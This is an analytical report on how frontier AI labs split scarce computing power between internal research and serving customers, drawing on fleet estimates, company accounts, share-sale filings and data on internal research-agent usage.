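# How AI companies divide scarce computing power between internal research and customers

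## What an AI company uses its computing power for, and why it is short

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence depend on computing power, or compute, which comes from very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. They need it both to develop new AI models and to run finished ones for people and businesses. A chip can't do both jobs at the same moment, so until more chips arrive, any compute a company gives to research is unavailable to customers. This division is called the company's compute split, and it affects how quickly the company's models improve and what customers pay. It also matters to outsiders judging what a company can do, because chips that aren't serving customers may be running unreleased models.

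This report is about frontier labs, the companies or divisions of companies that develop the most capable AI models. The five that probably have the most computing power are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceX's AI unit (formerly a separate company, xAI).

### Chip-hours, tokens and agents

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day provide 24,000 chip-hours. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour. Chip-hours can't be stored, so an hour when a chip sits idle is lost.

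A language model reads and writes text as tokens, fragments that average a little less than an English word. Producing output from a trained model is called inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, describes its two stages in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). In the first stage, prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel and keep the intermediate results in memory. In the second, decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must again fetch the stored results and the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The speed of prefill therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic, while the speed of decoding depends mainly on how fast they can read from memory.

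An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Koparkar, 2026), describes an agent that researches a company for an investor. It queries financial databases, searches news and filings, starts a second agent to compare the company with its peers, and writes a recommendation. The text from each step becomes input to the next, so later steps need far more computing power than the first. The post cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Nvidia sells the chips and benefits from a large number, but any accurate count would also show agents using more tokens, because the text accumulates.

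### From experiment to customer

A new model begins as a set of experiments. Researchers train small models to test changes in design or training data, discard most of the changes, and try the rest at larger scale. They also use older models to write or filter training data. All of this counts as R&D compute, as does the final training run, which produces the version that the company will release and can occupy many chips for weeks or months. At OpenAI in 2024, most R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

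Reinforcement learning comes late in training. The model produces many trial answers to problems, software grades them, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make successful answers more likely. Producing those answers is inference, though it happens inside a training run. Staff then test what the model can do and whether it is dangerous, which takes more inference.

After release, the model serves customers, which counts as external inference whether or not they pay. Safeguard classifiers, mostly smaller models, usually run alongside it to screen requests and replies for misuse, such as help with building weapons. They use more computing power as customer traffic grows, so they belong with external inference, although nobody buys their output. The company's own engineers and researchers also use the model, often before the public can, to write code and run experiments for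 its successor.

Some chips are idle, perhaps because they are between training runs, broken, or in reserve for the busiest hours of the day. Even chips in use run below their rated speeds. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

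Internal inference is hard to classify because the hardware doesn't show its purpose. In a single afternoon, one rack of chips could use the same model to answer customers' questions, generate trial answers for reinforcement learning and run a coding agent for an employee. A workable rule is to sort by purpose: trial answers, evaluations and agents that help to build models count as R&D compute, but an agent that repairs the company's billing system does not. Applying this rule requires internal records of who ran what and why. Companies also don't bill themselves for internal use, so Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had to track OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents by valuing it at the prices outside customers pay, which may not match the chip-hours used.

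### How large the fleets are

Chips differ too much in speed to be compared by count alone, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100, using the method in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It divides a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, equals about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 equals 2.53.

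OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have published the size of its computing fleet over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW (an estimate) at the end of 2025. Converting gigawatts to chips takes several assumptions, starting with what the 1.9 GW covers. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the computing equipment alone and a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads. With allowances for rounding and reporting error, Epoch AI's central value is 1.95 GW.

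Epoch next estimates the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips added each year resembled what Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier, to allow for installation. It then divides the power among the chip types. An H100 uses 1,275 watts with its share of the server, or about 1,450 with networking and other equipment; a GB200 uses about 2,090. Converting each type to H100-equivalents and adding them up gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

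This estimate can be checked against spending. Dividing a company's annual rate of spending on compute by the price of running one chip for a year (the hourly price times 8,760 hours) gives a number of chips. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch estimated spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour, which gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents. The same method gives 1.64 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. The two estimates for OpenAI differ more at the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000.

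The evidence for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 is weaker, because the main figure, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and a company raising money has reasons to slant its account of a rival. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but its reported cloud bill for the year, $6.8 billion, was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year or that its chips may be cheaper. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, has around 470,000 H100-equivalents, according to a separate analysis. Anthropic also rents a good deal of computing power elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible.

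All the fleet sizes below are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Frontier lab | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
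| SpaceX's AI unit | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its known data centres |

The order of the first two in the table is close to a guess. Google owned perhaps five million H100-equivalents, far more than OpenAI rented, but about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business, and DeepMind shared the rest with search, advertising and other services. The table is also a year old, and fleets in this industry triple or quadruple in a year. By November 2026 a single SpaceX site in Memphis, Colossus 2, had an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI (2026), nearly as many as OpenAI's whole fleet eleven months earlier.

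### Who owns the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of this hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Google and Meta mostly own their chips, so their labs' computing power depends on how much the parent company allocates to them.

Renting limits what a lab can do with its compute. Some of the inference on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models runs on services that cloud companies operate for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. The two labs also account for these chips differently. Anthropic pays for the chips and counts the full revenue from the services, and Epoch estimates that they made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft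 used to serve its models, so OpenAI's fleet figures probably leave them out. Including them could raise those figures by up to a quarter. The compute splits of the two companies therefore cover slightly different things.

Rental contracts also run for years, and a lab has to sign them before it knows how many customers it will have. A lab that signs for too little capacity has to turn customers or researchers away, while one that signs for too much pays for idle chips or looks for someone to take them. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026) reported that Anthropic's amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, shows about $895.4 billion in committed spending, nearly all for compute, against $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that capacity comes from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which sell competing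 models.

### The evidence of a shortage

In 2026 most signs pointed to a shortage of computing power. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks rental prices and helps AI labs find chips, compared the search for compute early in the year to booking seats on the last flight out in *The Great GPU Shortage*. By May the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in the year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI had spent on all its compute in 2025. Startups that lease capacity and resell it also found it harder to get enough, and some began to buy their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*.

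Manufacturers cannot quickly increase the supply of AI chips. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that sits beside the processor, and *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) identifies this memory as the bottleneck in production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, but its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Finished chips then need a data centre with power.

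High prices show that buyers are competing, but they do not show how far demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI tried to measure that in May 2026. For supply, it imagined that all the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million GPUs and 40% of world AI computing power at the end of 2025, were serving one model, Kimi K2.6, to users who each expect at least 35 tokens a second. The chips sit in racks of 72. Suppose that a rack of GB200s serves B users at once, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. In a simplified version of Epoch's calculation, the time to finish the batch is

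T = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

The first term is the time spent on arithmetic, and the second is the time spent moving data. The two can overlap, so the longer one determines the total time. The constant 869 is the time it takes to fetch the model's weights from memory a thousand times, once per output token. Each fetch serves all the users, so adding users raises the rack's total output until B, the number of users, reaches about 869. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, and each extra user only slows the others down. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, the turning point drops to about 130 users, so agents take up more of a company's fleet.

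After refining its estimate further and correcting for the inefficiency of real chips, Epoch estimated worldwide capacity at 20 billion output tokens a second for the short requests, 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens and 500 million for requests of 128,000. It expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

Demand could only be estimated from proxies. Google's token traffic and the estimated traffic of all providers were both growing about tenfold a year. The total for all providers was around 5 billion tokens a second, which the chips could have handled if requests were short or medium in length. Epoch also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, enough to overwhelm the chips if the requests were very long. The calculation therefore showed that a general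 shortage was approaching in May but had not yet arrived, and that it was likely to start with agents that take long inputs.

The gap between tenfold and 3.4-fold growth is less certain than it looks. Token counts do not distinguish large models from small ones, which use far less chip time per token, and prices changed over the period. Epoch acknowledges both problems and adds that efficiency gains can raise demand by making new uses affordable, or lower it by letting a small model replace a large one.

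Supply has also grown faster than chip speeds alone suggest. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The larger number comes from an index that includes memory and the links between chips. Li introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* because arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to inference. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, so a fleet's ability to serve agents can grow more than its size in H100-equivalents suggests. Growth of 4.6 times is still less than half the tenfold figure, but the two come from different methods, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful result.

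### Reports of spare servers

Toward the end of the year, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. In early December, the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, relayed that one of the sellers was a well-known startup with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month, and that prices for multi-year rentals had fallen considerably. One broker expected AI firms to start renting out their chips whenever they were not training a model.

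McKay also considers other evidence. TechCrunch reported in the same week that several indexes of GPU rental prices were holding roughly steady, which would suggest that the wrong companies hold the chips rather than that there are too many of them. But those indexes draw mostly on small specialist clouds and reveal little about Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which have most of the capacity. Figures from OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp do more to weaken the case for a shortage. They indicate that spending on AI has stalled because tokens became cheaper and customers did not increase their use enough to make up for it. Epoch's figure of tenfold growth in demand dates from the spring, so it is out of date if the stall is real and lasts.

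Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the sellers in these reports. Anthropic was a buyer, taking over capacity that SpaceX did not need, and Epoch AI estimated that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The evidence suggests that compute was short for most buyers in the first half of the year and easier to find by December, while the labs with the fastest-growing use were still taking all they could get. A softer rental market helps these labs somewhat, because a lab that wants to serve more customers can rent spare chips instead of taking chips from its researchers, if it can afford them and they suit the work.

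## What company accounts show about the split between research and customers

Frontier labs rarely reveal how many chip-hours they give to researchers and how many to customers, so outsiders rely mostly on company accounts, which group spending by purpose. Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells, which for an AI company is mostly inference for customers. Research and development covers experiments, training runs, and the pay of the people who do them. Removing everything except compute from both categories would show the compute split in dollars.

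Nobody outside the companies can calculate exactly how they split computing power between research and customers. The available figures come from audited accounts, share-sale filings, documents for investors and press reports, and most need some adjustment before they show the split.

### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI worked out a split for OpenAI in 2024 from figures that The Information and The New York Times had reported. OpenAI had told investors that it was spending $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, a cost it was amortizing over several years. Amortizing a cost means spreading it over several years' accounts instead of recording it all in the year the company spends the money. The $1 billion was therefore only the part of OpenAI's research bill that fell in 2024. Epoch assumed a two-year schedule, which makes the full bill $2 billion.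 It then added research to training, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them:

R&D compute = $3 billion + (2 × $1 billion) = $5 billion

R&D share = $5 billion ÷ ($5 billion + $1.8 billion) = 74%

Doubling the $1 billion charge is a guess, because under a two-year schedule the 2024 charge would normally also include half of 2023's research spending. If that spending was large, OpenAI spent less than $2 billion on research compute in 2024. The share barely depends on this adjustment. It is 69% if the $1 billion is left unadjusted and 77% if it is tripled for a three-year schedule.

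A bigger weakness is that the investor documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch still thought the total was about right. OpenAI took in around $3.7 billion that year and lost a great deal of money. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a believable margin of about 50%.

### OpenAI's audited accounts

Figures from OpenAI's audited accounts provide a better check. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them independently. Amounts below are in billions of dollars.

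| Line in the accounts | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

Epoch's figures for 2024 are consistent with these accounts. Its $1.8 billion for inference is less than the cost of revenue, and its $5 billion for R&D compute leaves $2.8 billion of R&D spending for staff and other costs.

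The most useful figures for 2025 are OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main supplier of rented chips. Of the $17.2 billion total, $10.59 billion (62%) was for R&D and 35% was for cost of revenue. Zitron interprets the R&D payments as mostly the cost of training models.

The 62% figure for R&D's share is a proxy for the compute split and could be off in either direction. It leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and any other suppliers. capefearadvisors calculated in *OpenAI, adding it up* that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue but only 55% of its R&D expense. Much of the remaining 45% of R&D expense is presumably staff pay, but some is probably compute from other suppliers. If OpenAI used those suppliers mainly for training, R&D's true share is above 62%.

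OpenAI's payments to Microsoft may also cover things besides chip time, such as software or a share of sales. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's 2025 cloud compute bill from all suppliers at $16.3 billion, which is less than OpenAI paid Microsoft alone. Either some of the money paid to Microsoft was for something else, or the estimate is too low.

Epoch also estimates that only about half of that bill, roughly $8 billion, went to R&D. The audited accounts suggest this is too low, since OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of costs from Microsoft alone as R&D. Cost of revenue also suggests a higher R&D share, because it was $7.5 billion, or 46% of $16.3 billion, and includes more than compute. For customers to have used half of the compute, at least another $650 million of their inference costs would have to be recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

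OpenAI may record some of the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing. Many people use ChatGPT without paying, and a company can count their inference either as a cost of running the service or as a cost of attracting people who may later pay. Zitron's figures don't show which treatment OpenAI chose. OpenAI's sales and marketing expense grew fivefold in a year, but Microsoft received only $0.53 billion of it. If all of that paid for free users' inference, customers' share of the Microsoft payments would rise from 35% to 38%, and R&D's would stay at 62%. Free use on other suppliers' chips could add to the amount spent on customers.

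R&D therefore probably accounted for between half and two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. That is lower than the 74% for 2024, but much of the difference may come from the change in method. In the audited accounts, R&D's share of combined spending on R&D and cost of revenue barely changed, from 75% in 2024 to 72% in 2025.

A public share-sale filing would settle some of this. According to capefearadvisors, OpenAI had submitted a draft confidentially by June 2026, so regulators could read it but investors could not. In July SemiAnalysis mentioned reports that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. For 2026, only a total is available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute, about three times as much as in 2025.

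### Anthropic before and after its filing

The figures for Anthropic in 2025 are less certain than OpenAI's because Epoch AI took them from The Information's report of projections that Anthropic made in December 2025. The company expected to spend $4.1 billion on training and to have a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, so revenue of $4.5 billion implies that Anthropic spent the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, on serving customers. If all of that went to inference, the split was 60% for R&D and 40% for customers.

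Epoch calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". Cost of revenue usually includes some staff and other expenses, so inference may have cost less than $2.7 billion. However, the two parts add up to $6.8 billion, and that total looks sound. It matches the cloud bill that The Information reported for the year, and Anthropic's later filings are consistent with it. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, lists $4.381 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025. To reach $6.8 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is between the roughly $2 billion it spent in the quarter before and the $3.4 billion it spent in the quarter after.

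Those filings began with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. They are better evidence than a leak, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a document. But they are preliminary, since the 2026 results are unaudited and Anthropic was still amending the document on November 17.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its half-year revenue grew from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion, so the expense fell from about $2 per dollar of revenue to 55 cents. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic tracks the ratio of revenue to compute and tells investors it aims to keep improving it.

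Dividing a lab's revenue by its whole compute bill, including research, doesn't show how the lab splits computing power between research and customers. Sacra warns that this ratio doesn't establish a gross margin either. A lab could improve the ratio by running more inference per chip, raising prices or cutting research.

The usual figure for the split comes from Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Downing writes that the S-1 divides up the $8.9 billion, with most going to R&D and less than a third "estimated to serve Claude customers". Anthropic itself disclosed the total, but the customers' share is an estimate and deserves less confidence.

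In 2025, serving customers cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving them in the first half of 2026 would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill, so the cost per dollar of revenue must have fallen, whatever the split. If less than a third of the bill went to customers, as the estimate suggests, the cost fell below 19 cents. Newer chips, better software and fuller servers could explain much of such a drop. A narrow definition of serving customers, such as one that leaves out free users or safeguard classifiers, could also explain much of it.

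If the estimate is right, Anthropic spent about $6 billion or more in six months on compute that did not serve customers, compared with $4.1 billion on training in all of 2025. Its research spending would then have grown faster than its inference costs, even while revenue grew 14-fold. This is plausible because a lab that earns more per chip can give more chips to its researchers.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

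Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's summary of their prospectuses, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of the year.

These are the clearest splits available, but they are a poor guide to how a frontier lab divides its computing power. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the period and Z.ai had $27 million, so neither had many customers. Any company that develops large models before it has many customers will have a high R&D share.

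The table gives all the splits as shares of compute spending. The percentages for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft don't add up to 100 because some of the money went to overheads and possibly to free users.

| Company and period | R&D | Customers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | Epoch AI's estimate from investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | Epoch AI's estimate |
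| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | 62% | 35% | Audited amounts, used as a proxy |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | Epoch AI's estimate from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most | under 33% | Disclosed total, estimated share for customers |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 79% | 21% | Prospectus |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | Prospectus |

R&D's share is at least about half in every row. It ranges from about 50% to 74% in the frontier labs' rows, but the methods differ too much for the order within that range to be meaningful.

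### The small share of final training runs

Final training runs for released models are a small part of R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

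The OpenAI figure covers models released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI estimated its cost from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). Multiplying these gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for all the models together is around $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of that spending.

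For most other models, the starting point is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 25% utilization, a hypothetical run of 10²⁴ operations on H800s would need about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same run would cost $3.7 million at 15% utilization and $1.6 million at 35%. Denain and Wu didn't know the true utilization, so they drew it many times from a range of plausible values, did the same for prices, and reported the middle of the results. They also compared each year's R&D spending with models released about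 three months later, because models are released some time after they are trained.

Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive on whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. In theory, these companies should need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' published work or train on the output of the leaders' models. MiniMax's higher share fits this theory, and Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude gives it some support. However, Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, although that is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes the work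 on Hailuo.

Epoch's summary puts MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for twelve months that include those nine. One of the periods is probably wrong, and if so, the split between research and customers calculated for MiniMax is less exact than it looks.

At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs made up only about 7% of all compute spending, while other R&D made up about two-thirds. The training cost of a released model is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the company had for research.

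### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, Meta and SpaceX do not publish a comparable split for their AI labs. Each lab is part of a larger business that also uses AI chips, so outsiders must first work out how much compute the lab gets, then how the lab divides it.

Google's chief financial officer said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025 and that just over half would do so in 2026. She did not specify whether she was measuring compute in chips, electrical power or dollars. The cloud share includes both inference for businesses that use Google's Gemini models and chips that Google rents to Anthropic and others. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. Together, these figures would leave only about 10% for search, advertising and consumer use of Gemini, which seems too little. The two figures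 may use different units, or one may be wrong.

Alphabet, Google's parent, also reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which was $16.76 billion in 2025. Alphabet describes it as primarily shared AI research and development, but it also includes legal and philanthropic costs. Google designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin, so an H100-equivalent probably costs it less than $1 an hour. If half of the expense went to compute, a scenario Epoch AI considered, it would pay for more than a million H100-equivalents at that price. Epoch thought this might be too many and concluded that DeepMind used roughly a million for R&D. That would be about 63% of Epoch's central estimate for DeepMind's fleet, but both numbers are so uncertain that the percentage means very little.

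Most of the evidence on Meta concerns a different division, between its AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Epoch shows that the lab could still get more than half of the AI chips, because some of the core business's spending may not be on AI. Suppose that 70% of capital spending goes on AI and that the core business takes 51% of the total. If the core business gets all of the 30% that is not for AI, AI for recommendations accounts for only the remaining 21% of the total, which is 30% of the spending on AI.

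Industry commentators guessed in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to Meta's AI lab. Epoch uses a range of 33% to 80% for the lab's share and calls it rough. None of these figures shows how much of the lab's compute went to research and how much to users.

SpaceX comes closest to publishing a split. According to its S-1, infrastructure and cloud computing costs rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion for AI research and by $412 million within cost of revenue. R&D therefore accounted for 78% of the combined increase. That figure covers one year's growth, not total costs, and it excludes GPU depreciation, which rose by $1.673 billion and is reported separately. SpaceX's AI segment also includes the social network X, so some of the cost of revenue is unrelated to AI models.

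A company that owns its chips records their cost as depreciation, which works much like amortization. SpaceX spent about $6 billion on its Colossus data centre in 2024, or $1 billion a year when spread over six years. Because the first chips started work in September, Epoch estimates that only about $300 million of this appeared as an R&D expense in 2024. A lab that rents would have recorded the rent for all the chips it used in those months. SpaceX's accounts are also becoming harder to use for estimating the split between research and customers, because since May 2026 it has rented a growing share of its chips to Anthropic and other companies.

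### Models that run on cloud partners' services

Anthropic's compute spending includes the chips that cloud partners use to serve its models, while OpenAI's leaves out Microsoft's. This difference affects the split between R&D and customers. Suppose two labs each report 60% for R&D and 40% for customers. The first follows OpenAI's practice, and including Microsoft's chips would add a quarter to its compute. Because all of that extra compute serves customers, R&D's share would fall to 48%. The second follows Anthropic's practice, and a tenth of the compute it reports runs on partners' services. Leaving that out would raise R&D's share to 67%. The second lab therefore devotes a larger share to R&D whether both labs include partners' chips (60% versus 48%) or both leave them out (67% versus 60%).

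The quarter is Epoch AI's high estimate for OpenAI. The tenth is a less direct estimate for Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. Epoch estimated that partners kept between 20% and 40% of what customers paid, which suggests sales of roughly $1 billion through partners, or more than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Since inference was about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending, the partners' services used roughly a tenth of the total.

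Neither practice is wrong, but the case for leaving out Microsoft's chips is stronger now that OpenAI receives none of Microsoft's revenue from these products. It received 20% until the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

The same difference affects revenue. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through its partners as revenue and records the partners' share as a sales and marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that its own method would cut Anthropic's annualized revenue from $30 billion to about $22 billion. Although this estimate comes from a competitor, it is a good reason not to compare the two companies' revenue per dollar of compute.

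### What a dollar of compute buys

All the splits above are in dollars, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of computing. SemiAnalysis estimates that a recent Google TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200, although the two have similar rated speeds. A lab that ran its research on cheap chips and served its customers on expensive ones would appear to spend less of its compute on research than it did. Anthropic's dollar split could easily understate or overstate research's share of its compute, because the company uses four kinds of chip and has its own software for deciding which work runs on which.

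Two chip-hours at the same price can also yield different amounts of computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to leave chips idle more than final training runs do, since jobs fail and researchers stop to fix bugs or decide what to try next. Final runs make up 10–20% of a lab's R&D spending, but may therefore account for a larger share of its computation.

Contract length made the biggest difference to compute costs in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that compute on short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year ones. The company's compute and infrastructure expense rose 78% from the second quarter to $9.863 billion in the third, though its fleet probably grew by much less. Short-term compute accounted for $5 billion of that expense.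 Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the same high prices largely caused the company's adjusted operating margin to fall from 19% to 15%.

Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with data centres that it leases for itself, which should lower the price. Accounting rules can treat part of a lease payment as interest, so that part might no longer appear in the compute and infrastructure line, even if the chips and the work they do stay the same.

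To see how high short-term prices could affect the split, suppose short-term compute cost twice as much per chip-hour as the rest. The $5 billion would then be 51% of Anthropic's spending in the quarter but only 34% of its chip-hours. If the company had used all its short-term chips for customers and all the others for research, R&D would have accounted for 49% of spending and 66% of chip-hours. With the reverse allocation, R&D would have accounted for 51% of spending but only 34% of chip-hours.

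## How much computing power goes to AI agents doing research inside the companies

No frontier lab publishes the share of its compute that goes to internal research agents, the AI systems that write code and run experiments for the company that built them. Company accounts don't show it either, because the cost of running these agents normally falls under research and development. A lab could run ten times as many agents, cut its other experiments to make room, and report the same R&D total.

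The indirect evidence comes mostly from OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organization was using more than $600 of agent inference a day at customer prices, and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median was close to zero in February, about $50 in April and about $150 in June, according to OpenAI's chart, reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools. Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the data and found that spending had lately been doubling about once a month.

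OpenAI also compared how long its agents ran with how long people worked. In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 agent-hours per person per workday, about the same as one agent running around the clock for each member of the research organization. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked.

Neither spending at customer prices nor running time directly shows how many chips the agents use. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that running time also doesn't measure output. An agent that spends all night on a job that would take a person an hour still adds a full workday to the count. OpenAI's figures also miss some agent use because its researchers change tools faster than the company can track them.

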